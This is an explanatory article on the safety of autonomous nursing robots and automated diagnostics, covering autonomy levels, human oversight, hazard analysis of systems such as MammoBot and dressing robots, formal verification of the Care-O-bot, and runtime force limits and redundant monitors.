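# Autonomous nursing robots and automated diagnostics in personal care: safety, assurance and human oversight

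## What these machines do and what acting without direct control means

Care robots are machines that help with nursing or personal care, whether they touch the person or only fetch, guide or monitor. Automated diagnostics are devices and programs that produce a diagnosis, a triage decision or an alarm that someone acts on before a clinician has interpreted the data. Hospitals, care homes and private households now use some of both. A nurse who steers a hoist sees what it is doing and is responsible for it. When the hoist steers itself, someone has to show beforehand that it is safe enough, decide what a human supervisor should do, and decide who is responsible if the care recipient (the person in the hoist) is harmed.

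*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out tasks, to some degree, in new surroundings and without complete outside control, and automation as the ability to perform a pre-specified task in a stable environment. A hospital lift is automated, while a robot that has to find its own way round a trolley left in the corridor has some autonomy. The more steps the robot decides without a human command, the more autonomy it has.

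*Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (National Engineering Policy Centre, 2023), which drew on interviews that Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering held with experts during 2021, stated that no healthcare system was then operating autonomously and making informed decisions in complex environments. Software that read scans gave advice, which a clinician confirmed, and surgeons controlled surgical robots from a console. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had already authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a result without needing a clinician to interpret it. IDx-DR does not contradict the 2023 statement, which was limited to complex environments, because it handles only one kind of picture and one disease. The report did not cover care in people's homes, but it warned that machines working there unsupervised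 would bring difficulties of their own.

### The machines, by what they do to a person

Carrying supplies is the most established use. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm that takes medicines and supplies around hospitals, is on sale in the United States. Serve Robotics (2026), which was then buying Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, reported in January that nearly 100 robots had made more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 hospitals. Those are company figures, and a count of completed deliveries doesn't measure how often a robot bumped into someone or needed rescuing. In August, Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out Moxi 2.0. The software in the Centre's 2023 examples did not learn in use, but Diligent uses the fleet's experience to update the model that guides its robots, so a Moxi that a hospital checked in August may behave somewhat differently by December. PYMNTS, a business news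 site, reported that NEURA Robotics launched a robot on 30 September 2026 that moves hospital beds, but only empty ones.

The current example of a robot for guiding and reminding is Alter-Ego, which is 1.2 metres tall, has arms and movable eyebrows, and is on trial at the Maugeri Hospital in Milan. According to The Straits Times' *‘Alter-Ego’*, an agency report from June 2026, it brings water, leads patients to their treatment, and collects their pain ratings on a chest screen and sends them straight to the ward's nurses. An operator was driving it remotely at the time, and the team planned to let it work autonomously from July. In Boursorama's *Un robot avec sourcils et mains* (2026), a neurologist at the hospital told the same agency that carers kept every task involving patient contact for themselves.

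Machines that sense and raise an alarm are already ordinary consumer goods. If an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and the wearer then stays motionless for about a minute, it starts a countdown and calls the emergency services without a clinician first looking at the data.

Robots that dress people remain laboratory prototypes, including the three research systems described below. Aletta, a Dutch robot that draws blood, has reached trials on patients. The MiniMed 780G insulin pump is already on sale. It adjusts its dose every five minutes using readings from a glucose sensor, although the wearer still has to enter meals. The diagnostic system IDx-DR is also still on sale, now under the name LumineticsCore.

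Whether a machine counts as a personal care product or a medical device depends more on the purpose its maker declares than on its machinery. Both EU and US law treat a machine as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and EU law also includes machines intended to compensate for a disability. The same robotic arm could therefore fall into either category, depending on whom the maker says it is for. ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots in the personal care category. The first product certified to it was Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that splits so that half becomes a reclining wheelchair, according to Yanko Design's *This Self-Driving Hospital Chair Wants to Retire Hollywood’s Dramatic Gurney Sprint* (2026).

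### A ladder of autonomy, and a sleeve

Researchers have proposed many scales of autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) offers one with six levels, from hard-coded behaviour to full autonomy in all conditions, and mentions an older ten-level scale by Beer and colleagues. Four levels are enough for most purposes. Under direct control, a person commands every movement. Under shared control, the person and the machine divide the decisions. Under supervised autonomy, the machine does the task alone while someone watches, or is on call, and can stop it. In unsupervised action, nobody is watching. The labels vary between authors. The survey *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023) applies "shared control with human initiative" to a robot that senses, plans and acts while a human monitors it, which others would call supervised autonomy.

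Helping someone put on a sleeve shows what changes from rung to rung. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites US statistics in which 92% of nursing facility residents and people receiving care at home needed help with dressing. The task is hard for a robot because cloth changes shape as it moves and hides the arm from the camera. A small change in the angle of the elbow can snag the fabric where no camera can see it, and the person may reach up at any moment to scratch an itch.

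Under direct control, a carer or the care recipient steers the robot's arm with a joystick or similar device. That person makes every decision, and has to notice a snag and let go of the control before it hurts the recipient. This often fails when the recipient is steering. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) points out that the controls people with motor impairments can use are slow, imprecise and tiring, and that steering an arm with many joints through them is often impractical.

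Shared control leaves the goal and the final decision with the person and gives the fine, fast work to the machine. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that divides the work roughly this way. The robot pulls the sleeve up from wrist to shoulder and measures the force. It treats up to 15 newtons as normal and 15 to 35 as a possible snag. Anything above 35 newtons (about the weight of 3.5 kilograms) counts as hazardous, and the robot pauses and asks the wearer, through a chatbot, whether to free the cloth by hand or give up.

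In one logged snag, the force took about seven and a half seconds to climb from 15 newtons to 35. The robot paused roughly five milliseconds after the force reached the limit, and within another half second its arm had gone slack enough for the wearer to move the cloth. The wearer confirmed the fix five seconds after the prompt. Because the robot paused on its own, the wearer did not have to decide quickly. Over 12 trials, wearers freed 25 of 31 serious snags and chose to abandon the dressing in the other six. However, the wearers were two healthy members of the research group, and the researchers caused the snags on purpose, so real snags might tighten faster.

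At the next level, the machine pulls the sleeve on by itself while a person can still stop it. Hao and colleagues tested such a system on 12 people aged 21 to 39. Their robot chose a new movement about once a second, for up to 80 seconds, while the participants raised their arms, scratched their heads or improvised. A trial ended if the participant asked, if the robot stopped making progress, or if the force passed 18 newtons. In the 168 of 264 trials that used the new method, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. With an automatic force limit, the person watching no longer has to catch a hard pull in time, but they still have to notice what a force sensor misses, such as pain at a low force or a wearer who has changed their mind. Rafiq and colleagues' robot slows down when the wearer reports pain, and abandons the task once it cannot go any slower.

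They also ran three trials with these protections switched off, which give a fair picture of human supervision as the only safeguard. The robot kept pulling through every snag. The force rose to between 40 and 60 newtons, and in all three trials the wearer had to hit the emergency stop. A person needs perhaps a second to notice trouble, decide and reach a button. These wearers were healthy, expected a snag and had the button to hand, but the force still went well past the limit before they stopped the robot.

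One team's robot stops at 18 newtons and another's at 35. The robots are different, so the readings may not be strictly comparable, but neither limit comes from the people who would use the machine. Rafiq and colleagues set theirs partly from sessions in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy volunteers who were imitating the stiff arms of stroke patients, and they expect to revise it for older people and stroke patients.

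None of these systems reaches the highest level of autonomy, at which the robot would have to recognise every snag, judge when to give up and fetch help with nobody watching. Rafiq and colleagues let their robot free snags by itself. It freed 20 of 23, in a little over seven seconds on average, and gave up on the others after about 40 seconds. A newer laboratory system, in *Dressing in Motion* (2026), succeeded in 89% of 252 trials. Each trial ended on improper contact between garment and body or on a stall of more than five seconds. In a laboratory, a researcher can free a snagged sleeve, but someone living alone would be left half dressed, with an arm caught, until somebody came.

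The level of autonomy does not by itself determine how safe an arrangement is. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026), a formal model of people and machines sharing control, describes each situation by both the level of autonomy and the attention available for judging the machine's proposed action. A carer watching the sleeve and a carer two rooms away with a pager both count as supervisors, but only the first could stop a snag within seven seconds.

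### Oversight before, during and after

Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, stop or overrule the machine. It takes three forms, depending on when the person becomes involved. In one, a person approves each action before the machine takes it, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". The Centre described medical image software this way in 2023, with the clinician deciding whether to accept the program's suggestions. This form suits decisions that are few and slow. Hao and colleagues' robot makes up to 80 movements to put on one sleeve, and a carer who had to approve each of them would find it easier to put the sleeve on by hand.

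A person who is "on the loop" watches the machine and can stop it. This takes less effort per action, but the person must be paying attention and able to react in time. Review afterwards means checking records of what the machine did. It comes too late for the person already hurt, though it can protect the next one. For a pump that changes a dose every five minutes, day and night, it is the only form of oversight that a clinic can realistically provide. It depends on the machine keeping good records. Rafiq and colleagues could reconstruct their snag to the millisecond because the robot had logged it.

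Automated diagnostics fit this scheme a little awkwardly because they have no movement to stop. Instead, a person can intervene after the result and before it is acted on. This window may last weeks for a referral to an eye clinic, but only a short countdown for an alarm that calls an ambulance.

### Harm, and why a ward is unlike a factory

Hutler and colleagues argue that designers have to specify which types of harm a robot must avoid, because an instruction to "do no harm" does not specify them. Physical harm, such as a bruise, a fall or a wrenched shoulder, is the most obvious type. A wrong or missed diagnosis causes harm later and less visibly, through treatment that the person did not need or did not get. Harm to dignity or privacy may leave no visible sign. A dressing robot, for example, has to keep a camera on someone who is partly undressed. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* notes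 that users can feel disempowered and vulnerable when a machine wrongly infers what they want.

A single task can carry more than one of these risks. Nobody at the Milan hospital has considered letting Alter-Ego hand out pills, mainly because, according to the neurologist, nurses check on patients while giving out medicine. Without a nurse on the round, a task that looks like simple carrying could lead to a missed diagnosis.

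Much of what engineers know about robot safety comes from factories and transfers badly to personal care. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) distinguishes robots that work apart from people, robots that share a space with people but do a separate task, and robots that work with a person on the same task at the same time. Factories can often fence robots off and treat any contact as a fault, but dressing, feeding and lifting someone require contact. A robot that stopped at the first touch could not do these tasks, so the designer has to decide how much force is acceptable, on which part of the body, and for whom. Stopping can also be risky, since a hoist that halts partway through a lift leaves the person suspended.

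A factory can train its workers and keep everyone else out, but a care recipient may be frail, confused, asleep or unable to speak, and may be alone with the robot. The safeguards in these prototypes rely heavily on that person. The emergency stop needs a free hand, and the chatbot took typed commands, though Rafiq and colleagues plan to move to speech. Typing could be hard for someone with one arm in a sleeve and perhaps little strength in the other. Most of the volunteers in Hao and colleagues' preparatory sessions had tired arms by the end, even though they were in their twenties.

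## Hazard analysis: finding what can go wrong before a patient is involved

When a robot is meant for frail patients, engineers use hazard analysis to find problems before it touches anyone. With healthy volunteers, researchers can try out a dressing robot, ask afterwards whether an arm ached, and then adjust the machine. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving before the patient is ready. Analysts go through the design step by step, usually with a flow chart, work out how the system could get into such a state, and change the design to prevent it or reduce the harm.

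Some older methods concentrate on parts that break. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and reason back to the failures that could have caused it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each component and work out what happens if it fails. Both work well for faults such as a worn motor or a dead sensor. They are less helpful when every part works but the person and the machine misunderstand each other, which is quite likely when a patient first encounters a robot.

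The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team brainstorming method from the 1960s, adapts better. The team takes a short list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and imagines the process departing from its design in each of those ways. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, adapted the method to robots that work with people. He wanted a technique that engineers could use from the start of development, that treated human activity as a source of hazard, and that focused on the robot's tasks rather than its parts.

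### SHARD and STPA

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. The team first charts the whole procedure as actions and decisions, then applies five guide words to each one. "Omission" means the robot does not perform the service when someone needs it. "Commission" means it performs the service without a valid reason. "Early" and "late" mean the timing is wrong, either by the clock or relative to another event. "Value" means the robot performs the service at the right time but with the wrong content, such as a wrong angle or too much force.

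For every deviation that seems plausible, the analysts list its possible causes, its likely effect, and anything already in the design that would detect or contain it. If those safeguards aren't enough, the analysts propose a change. They end up with a long table that lets readers trace each new safety requirement to the possible mishap that prompted it.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. Analysts model the system as a set of controllers (people or software), the processes they control and the feedback they receive. They then examine each command a controller can give. For example, a radiographer might use a remote control to nudge a robot's arm upwards under a patient's shoulder. She could cause harm by giving the command when the shoulder is already at its limit,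 withholding it when the patient is slipping, giving it before the patient has braced, or holding the button down too long.

After listing the unsafe commands, the analysts look for reasons why a sensible person might issue them. The display may lag, the instructions may be unclear, or the person may be mistaken about what state the robot is in. The analysts then turn each reason into a design constraint, worded so that someone can test whether the finished machine meets it.

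### A robot that holds the patient still

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to MammoBot, a two-armed robot under development in York. Mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, requires a woman to hold awkward positions against the machine, in some views with an arm raised. Staff can't support her during the exposure because of the radiation. The team estimates that tens of thousands of eligible women in the UK, many of them wheelchair users, face substantial barriers to screening for physical reasons.

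MammoBot's arms end in 3D-printed supports that fit under the patient's arms. Sensors at the robot's wrists measure force, and thermal cameras track the patient's posture, because ordinary video would have produced identifiable pictures of her. The robot is still a research prototype. The team has tested it on a weighted 50-kilogram mannequin and on a team member in front of a mock-up of the X-ray machine. The mannequin test confirmed that safe support needs two robotic arms.

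Before the analysis, the team had to agree on what would happen during an examination. A radiographer in the group mapped the existing procedure, and the roboticists identified which tasks the arms could take over and where a person had to confirm. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, explained the physical and psychological difficulties that people with limited mobility may have when being positioned, so the team added comfort checks.

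The resulting workflow has eight stages. The system tests itself, identifies which of three views comes next, and detects the patient's posture. It plans a path for the robotic arms and, once the radiographer approves it, moves the patient into position. After any small adjustments, the radiographer takes the X-ray, and the arms then go slack to release the patient.

The team derived 19 initial requirements from this workflow. The robot had to respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second, help the patient hold her posture to within 5 millimetres, and allow fine adjustments of 2 millimetres. It also had to detect fatigue or discomfort, and pause or stop immediately if either person asked. Very little of the list specified when the robot must not act.

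### One step in full: raising the patient's arm

For the angled views, the robot lifts the patient's arm on a 3D-printed paddle and holds it there. The table applies the team's entries for the positioning stage to this movement.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Existing protection | New requirement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not lift the arm | Disabled drive, active emergency stop or communication fault | The session stalls with the patient half positioned and uncomfortable | Fault message and an alert to the operator | Guide the operator through recovery before another attempt | Medium |
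| Commission | The robot lifts the arm with no authorisation | Stray command, outdated motion plan or mistaken click | The lift startles the patient or makes unintended contact | Explicit confirmation, plus limits on speed and force | Require the operator's confirmation and enforce protective zones | High |
| Early | The lift begins before all the checks are complete | Nobody has confirmed that the patient is ready, or the posture check is still running | The patient moves before she is prepared | Software block until the checks are complete | Enable the motors only with patient ready, posture valid and operator's consent | High |
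| Late | The lift begins after a delay | Slow processing or communication | Discomfort grows and the session drags | Timer and a notice to the operator | Give arm commands priority and keep motion plans efficient | Annoyance |
| Value | The robot uses the wrong angle, speed or limit | Calibration error or mismatched units | Excessive force or overreach | Automatic stop on abnormal force or position | Calibrate regularly, set cautious defaults and preview the movement | High |

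A "high" rating means a direct or credible path to harm. "Annoyance" covers delay, frustration and mild anxiety. In several rows, the new requirement tightens a protection the design already had. For the "early" deviation, for example, the motors must now stay disabled until all three conditions hold, whereas before only the software held the motion back.

The team used STPA only for actions by people, since SHARD had already covered the technical faults. At this stage, one unsafe action is for the radiographer to ignore signs of distress and let the lift go ahead. This can happen even when the robot's motion plan is valid and its force is within limits, for example if the patient has a painful shoulder that nobody has noted. The protection is to monitor force and the patient's voice, and the team added a requirement that somebody confirm the patient is ready before the movement starts. This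 confirmation does not protect against pain that starts during the lift. For a patient who has difficulty communicating once the arm is moving, the team recommended a stop signal that takes very little effort to give.

### What the analysis found, and what it changed

The full SHARD table contains 77 deviations across 18 actions and decisions, and more than two in five of them have the highest rating. Ratings vary sharply by guide word. The team rated seven of the 12 "early" deviations high, including taking an X-ray before the patient is steady and releasing her while she still needs support. It rated only two of the 14 "late" deviations high, and both could delay a stop, one because the system detects a fault too slowly and the other because a stop request takes too long to reach the motors.

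The STPA table adds 35 unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, 19 of them rated high. It also lists seven general errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading a status light or trusting the automation too much. The radiographers' errors tended to involve attention, timing and interpretation. Patients might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or be unable to communicate discomfort. Both groups' errors clustered where the robot reads the patient's posture and where it moves her.

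Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature action and misread system state rather than component failure. The tables support this, but partly because of the method. The team restricted STPA to human actions, so that half of the study was unlikely to find component failures. In the SHARD half, nine of the 15 "value" deviations are rated high, and their causes include ordinary technical faults such as calibration drift, corrupt memory and confused units. The counts also cover only what the analysts thought of, so they don't show what share of real accidents each cause would produce.

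The hazard analysis led the team to revise all 19 requirements and add eight more. The one-second response now applies only after the system has finished its start-up checks, validated the posture and confirmed that the patient is ready. The robot may correct the patient's posture only once she has been stable for a minimum time, and it pauses automatically if she becomes unstable. The X-ray stays locked until four conditions hold at once: a stable posture, motionless robotic arms, the patient's assent and the radiographer's confirmation. After any interruption, the posture, motion plan and readiness must be checked again before the robot continues.

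Several of the additions concern what people know about the machine. The display has to show when a posture reading is provisional and why the robot is waiting. People must be able to see at every stage whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving on. The team did not want to rely on training for this, and a patient who attends screening once every three years would get little practice.

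Some of these requirements are in tension. Each enforced wait makes a premature movement less likely, but it also keeps a woman with a weak upper body in an uncomfortable position for longer. The team rated a late X-ray as a medium hazard, partly because she may tire. The revised requirements do not set the length of the wait.

Stopping raises a similar problem. A protective stop halts the motion but leaves the system powered and its sensors running. Another new requirement is that after a fault or interruption, the robot must move to a low-force, low-rigidity posture before anyone intervenes, so that it doesn't pin the patient. But the SHARD table also gives a high rating to any release that removes support while the patient is relying on it. Whether holding or releasing is safer depends on how much of the patient's weight the robot is carrying at that moment, and the engineers will have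 to settle that by measurement.

### The ward around the machine

Designers can write the procedure for a new robot, but an intensive care unit already has procedures for giving drugs by drip, and its staff depart from them every day, often for good reasons. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) examined these departures in a 20-bed unit in the English Midlands, where clinicians wanted to know how automated and autonomous technology could help. The study was part of the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project, whose recommendations the standards body BSI and Britain's institute for ergonomics have been considering.

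The team used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to analyse the clinical system rather than a pump. In FRAM, analysts break work into functions, record how each varies in practice, and trace how variation in one affects the others. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists met with specialists in safety, computing and human factors about once a month between September 2018 and May 2019. They identified 38 functions, from ordering the drug and preparing the infusion to double-checking and documenting it.

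Nurses are supposed to give drugs against a written prescription, but in an emergency the doctor may give the order aloud while putting in a central line and write the prescription afterwards. Sometimes the nurse is the first to see what the patient needs and prompts the doctor. Furniss and colleagues also found that staff double-checked drugs to differing degrees and sometimes used a drip site that showed early signs of infection. They deliberately did not label any of this as error. The unit needs both the clear record of a written order and the speed of a spoken one.

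An analyst who automated the pump from the official procedure would probably list "infusion starts without a prescription" as a commission and have the software block it. On the real ward, that block could delay an urgent drug, which is an omission and perhaps a worse one. The five guide words can lead to either answer, depending on whether the person drawing the flow chart knows about spoken orders.

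One limitation of the study is that the investigators were also the participants. They also relied mainly on workshops, with two walkthroughs of the process and demonstrations of the equipment, so they recorded how clinicians on the project described their work. A month of bedside observation might have revealed other things, and another hospital might work differently.

### Hazards that are not injuries

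The MammoBot tables have only one level for harm that is not physical, "annoyance", which Stefanakos and colleagues accept is too coarse. Mild irritation can build into distress over a session, and a loss of privacy or dignity is not an annoyance. They plan to add finer levels with the help of patients and clinicians.

A group led from the University of Hertfordshire has tried to extend the guide words to this kind of harm. Menon, Holthaus and Lakatos (2024) argued that ethical concerns about assistive robots need early attention because the robots touch people and may use interactions designed to win their trust. They also wanted future users, relatives and care staff to take part in the analysis, although they may not know the technical language. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into two workshop methods. In the first, participants improve a plain description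 or story about the robot until an outsider can follow it, and in the second, they use that text to look for ethical hazards.

The second method has eight guide words, including "more", "less", "opposite" and "never". It measures deviation from what the user expects, whereas SHARD measures deviation from the design, so a robot can work as its makers intended and still produce a hazard. For example, participants might discuss what would happen if a robot reminded someone to take a medicine earlier than she expected, or acted with more autonomy than she expected.

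The group held two such workshops. Five university researchers worked with a humanoid robot called ARI, and 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield worked with a smaller robot called Pepper. Participants in both workshops considered a robot that gives medicine reminders, one that detects loneliness and offers a video call, and one that suggests stretching exercises to someone who has been sitting still.

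Most of the hazards they found, such as deception and loss of privacy, already appear in BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design, but three do not. If the robot keeps telling a user that she is lonely, she may begin to doubt her own feelings. A user from a culture that values stillness may come to think that she ought to prefer exercise, and lose touch with her own customs. A user may also start to associate company with being unwell or bored if the robot always offers it as a remedy. These three hazards are quite subtle, and an engineer working alone might well have missed them.

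It is less clear whether the guide words were responsible. Of the participants in the school workshop who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method, but no comparison group discussed the same robots without it. Time ran short, so the participants covered only some of the guide words and functions. No participants belonged to the frail older population that the paper addresses. Menon and colleagues tested the storytelling method separately, on fiction by writers in Belfast, and have yet to run the two methods together. They present the results as a proof of concept.

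### How much the method can show

All these techniques depend on the people applying them, because a guide word can only prompt someone to think of the painful shoulder or the spoken order. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) examined how much such analyses miss. One researcher applied SHARD and STPA to a two-armed robot that helps people into jackets, gowns and shoes, and listed 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. A different researcher then assessed the methods' shortcomings, so that knowledge of the gaps would not influence the analysis.

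The analysis had substantial gaps. It handled the timing of joint actions incompletely, treated other people mainly as a source of distraction or injury to the user, and overlooked harm to a relative or pet who strayed into the robot's reach. It also had no good way to represent effects that build up over months. The researchers proposed a sixth guide word, "periodically", which might lead a clinician to notice that helping too often could make someone dependent. They also warned that the number of possible situations in a real home grows too fast for experts to list by hand. Even this test probably understates the problem, because the second researcher could only point to omissions that somebody had already thought of.

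The ratings also depend on judgement. In the MammoBot tables, a radiographer's over-reliance on automation is rated high where it leads to unsafe contact forces, while automation bias that leads her to miss an unsafe movement is rated medium. The recommended remedies are to "require active monitoring" and to "encourage human oversight", but neither makes it easier to stay vigilant. Experiments on how often supervisors miss errors suggest that this advice may not be enough.

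The analysis also does not give a failure rate. Its tables record that MammoBot could move too early, how serious that would be and what should prevent it, but a hospital could not learn from them how many times this would happen in 10,000 examinations.

Stefanakos and colleagues describe their requirements as material for later verification and testing, and explicitly not as a guarantee of safety. At the design stage, a team has no finished robot whose failures it could count, and a made-up probability that a radiographer will misread a screen would add only false precision. Changing the design also costs much less at this point than after the robot is built. Most teams would otherwise rely on unstructured brainstorming, which depends just as much on imagination and leaves less of a record. With a SHARD table, a critic can at least see which deviations the team considered and identify any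 it missed.

There is a good case for doing the analysis early, but it can't show whether the machine that reaches the ward matches the design. The MammoBot team analysed a flow chart, and if a programmer later implements one of the locks wrongly, the table will still list the hazard as dealt with. The team therefore plans to check the locks and timing in the built system, then carry out usability studies, simulation and eventually clinical trials. If a robot's software changes after delivery, as Moxi's does, someone would need to check the robot against the analysis again after each update.

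## Verification, built-in limits and the safety case

After writing a requirement such as "the arm must not move before the patient is ready", engineers must check whether the robot's software meets it. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. In formal verification, engineers describe the robot's rules mathematically and have a program check every situation that the description allows.

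Suppose a home robot has to respond when someone falls. Engineers model it as a set of states, such as "waiting", "fall detected", "asking the person" and "calling a carer", with transitions that take the robot from one state to another. They then state a property, for example that an unanswered fall alarm always reaches a carer. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, it looks roughly like this:

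always (fall alarm and no answer → eventually carer alerted)

A program called a model checker checks every path through the states for one that breaks the property. It might find a path on which the robot detects a fall, asks the person if she is all right, and then stops checking on her because its battery is low and the rule for returning to the charger has priority. The program prints that path, and the engineers correct the rule. If no such path exists, the property holds for the model. But if the engineers left the carer's phone out of the model, "alerted" means only that the robot placed a call.

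### The Care-O-bot study

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, applied formal verification to the Care-O-bot, a mobile home-assistance robot with one arm and a tray. The robot worked in a three-bedroom house near Hatfield that the University of Hertfordshire had fitted with more than 50 sensors. A set of 31 rules governed its decisions. Under one rule, if the tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray, and turns the light white once the tray has stopped.

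The team translated the rules into a model and added a simulated person. Each hour from noon to nine in the evening, this person could do one of six things, such as watching television, going to the kitchen or sending the robot there. The model checker then tested four properties:

- If the robot registers an instruction to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If it registers an instruction to go to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
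- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked about it, the robot eventually comes over and asks whether the person wants to watch television.
- At five o'clock, the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

All four held. The slowest check covered 576,317 states and took 18 seconds on a laptop.

Six activities describe a person's day only crudely, so the team had someone live in the house for about four and a half days while the sensors logged their activities. They then let the simulated person choose among 26 activities, most of them from the log, and the model grew to more than 1.1 million states. When they also let activities overlap, such as eating and taking medicine, the model passed four million states and each check took about 14 minutes. The four properties still held. This growth suggests that a fuller model of a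 household, with visitors and a second resident, could quickly become too large for the computer to check.

These properties are modest. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that reached the kitchen hours after the request would satisfy the first one. The medicine property covers only what the robot registers, so it would hold even if the person never heard a reminder or took the pill. The team also assumed perfect sensors, so the proof doesn't cover a broken pressure mat in the sofa. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) observed that most formal work on robots concentrated on the robot's internal structure. Webster and colleagues did put much of their effort into modelling the person, although they took the activities from a single resident.

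### Adding probabilities

Everyone knows that a snag can happen with a dressing robot, so it is more useful for engineers to calculate how likely a snag is to end badly than to prove that one can happen. In probabilistic model checking, they assign a probability to each transition between states, and a program calculates the chance of reaching a given state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review of the field, mentions a long-running project that used the technique on mobile robots in offices and care homes.

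Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, applied it to the sleeve-pulling prototype from Sheffield. Their model has ten states, including a possible snag, a snag that worsens unnoticed, a request for the wearer's help, an abandoned task and a completed one. They wrote their requirements as limits on probability, where F means "at some point in the future":

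P < 0.1 [F task abandoned]

P > 0.9 [F dressing complete]

The robot is meant to revise the probabilities as it works. It combines a starting estimate with what it has observed, according to the formula

new estimate = c/(c + k) × starting estimate + k/(c + k) × observed rate

where k is the number of observations and c sets how much weight the starting estimate keeps. With invented numbers, if the starting estimate for a snag is 5%, c is 10, and the robot then meets three snags in ten dressings, the new estimate is half of 5% plus half of 30%, or 17.5%. (The full method also gives recent observations more weight.) Because the engineers work out the formula for each risk in advance, the robot only has to put in the new numbers. If a risk passes its threshold, the robot slows down, goes slack or abandons the task.

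The results show how risk changes with the assumed probabilities. Better snag detection sharply reduces the chance that a snag worsens unnoticed. Reliable help from the wearer can make up for a robot that is poor at freeing snags, and vice versa. Both findings are plausible, but the team did not report whether the prototype meets the 10% and 90% limits. The laboratory trials don't settle this either, because their snags were deliberate and nobody knows how often ordinary wearers would encounter one.

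The model starts again after an abandoned attempt, so "dressing complete at some point" would count it as a success even if the robot dressed the person only on the third try. The paper's simplified formula for unnoticed worsening gives about −1.6 if the chance of detecting a snag is 0.9 and the chance of merely continuing to monitor it is 0.5. A probability can't be negative, so the team presumably rescaled the formula before drawing the maps, and the exact values on them are hard to rely on.

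### Limits that act during use

Engineers also build in protections that work while the robot is moving. A force cap stops the robot from pulling harder than a set limit. A speed cap gives people more time to react and softens any collision. Compliant control makes the arm give way like a spring when someone pushes it. An independent monitor is a separate device or program that watches the main controller and can override it.

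Rafiq and colleagues' dressing prototype combines several of these protections. A camera tracks the wearer's arm while the robot pulls the sleeve. When the force exceeds 35 newtons, the robot makes a protective stop and then switches its arm to compliant control, so that the cloth goes slack.

If the wearer leaves the robot to clear the snag, it draws its gripper back, changes its path slightly and pulls again, repeating this for up to 40 seconds. If that fails, it opens the gripper, moves to a safe position and returns to its starting point.

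In three further trials, the wearer reported pain. The robot slowed down each time, but it finished the sleeve in only one trial and stopped at the elbow in the other two.

The force cap worked in the laboratory, where the highest force the team recorded with the controls on was 36.2 newtons, just over the limit. In one logged trial, the robot stopped between four and 141 milliseconds after the force crossed the limit. Even the longest delay is short, but a team that wanted to prove an upper bound on force would have to use the longest possible delay, which one trial is unlikely to have included.

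The same log shows a drawback of fixed limits. While the robot tried to free a snag, the force climbed back to 35 newtons three times. The software recorded the cloth as free after 40.8 seconds, but the robot still let go of the sleeve because the time limit was 40 seconds.

Engineers can verify simple limits. It is much easier to prove that a monitor with three rules always stops the arm than to prove that a complicated controller never needs stopping. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a radiation-measuring robot with a separate supervisor that has three modes. The supervisor restricts the robot's speed as the readings rise, and at a critical level the robot halts where it is until someone retrieves it. A care robot would need a different response at the critical level if it was holding a person.

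### Two monitors and one sensor

Adding a second monitor can greatly reduce the calculated number of missed events. In a hypothetical example, a robot carries out 1,000 dressings and uses too much force in 20 of them (2%). One monitor misses 1% of such events, and a second misses 5%. If they fail independently, the expected number of events that both miss is 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01.

If both monitors read the same force sensor, and the first monitor misses events only when that sensor is faulty, the second monitor misses the same events and adds nothing. The better estimate is then the first monitor's own figure, 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, which is 20 times as many. The middle row of the table assumes that the shared sensor causes half of the first monitor's misses.

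| How the monitors fail | Missed events per 1,000 dressings | Roughly one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01 | 100,000 dressings |
| Half of the first monitor's misses come from the shared sensor | 0.1 | 10,000 dressings |
| All of them do | 0.2 | 5,000 dressings |

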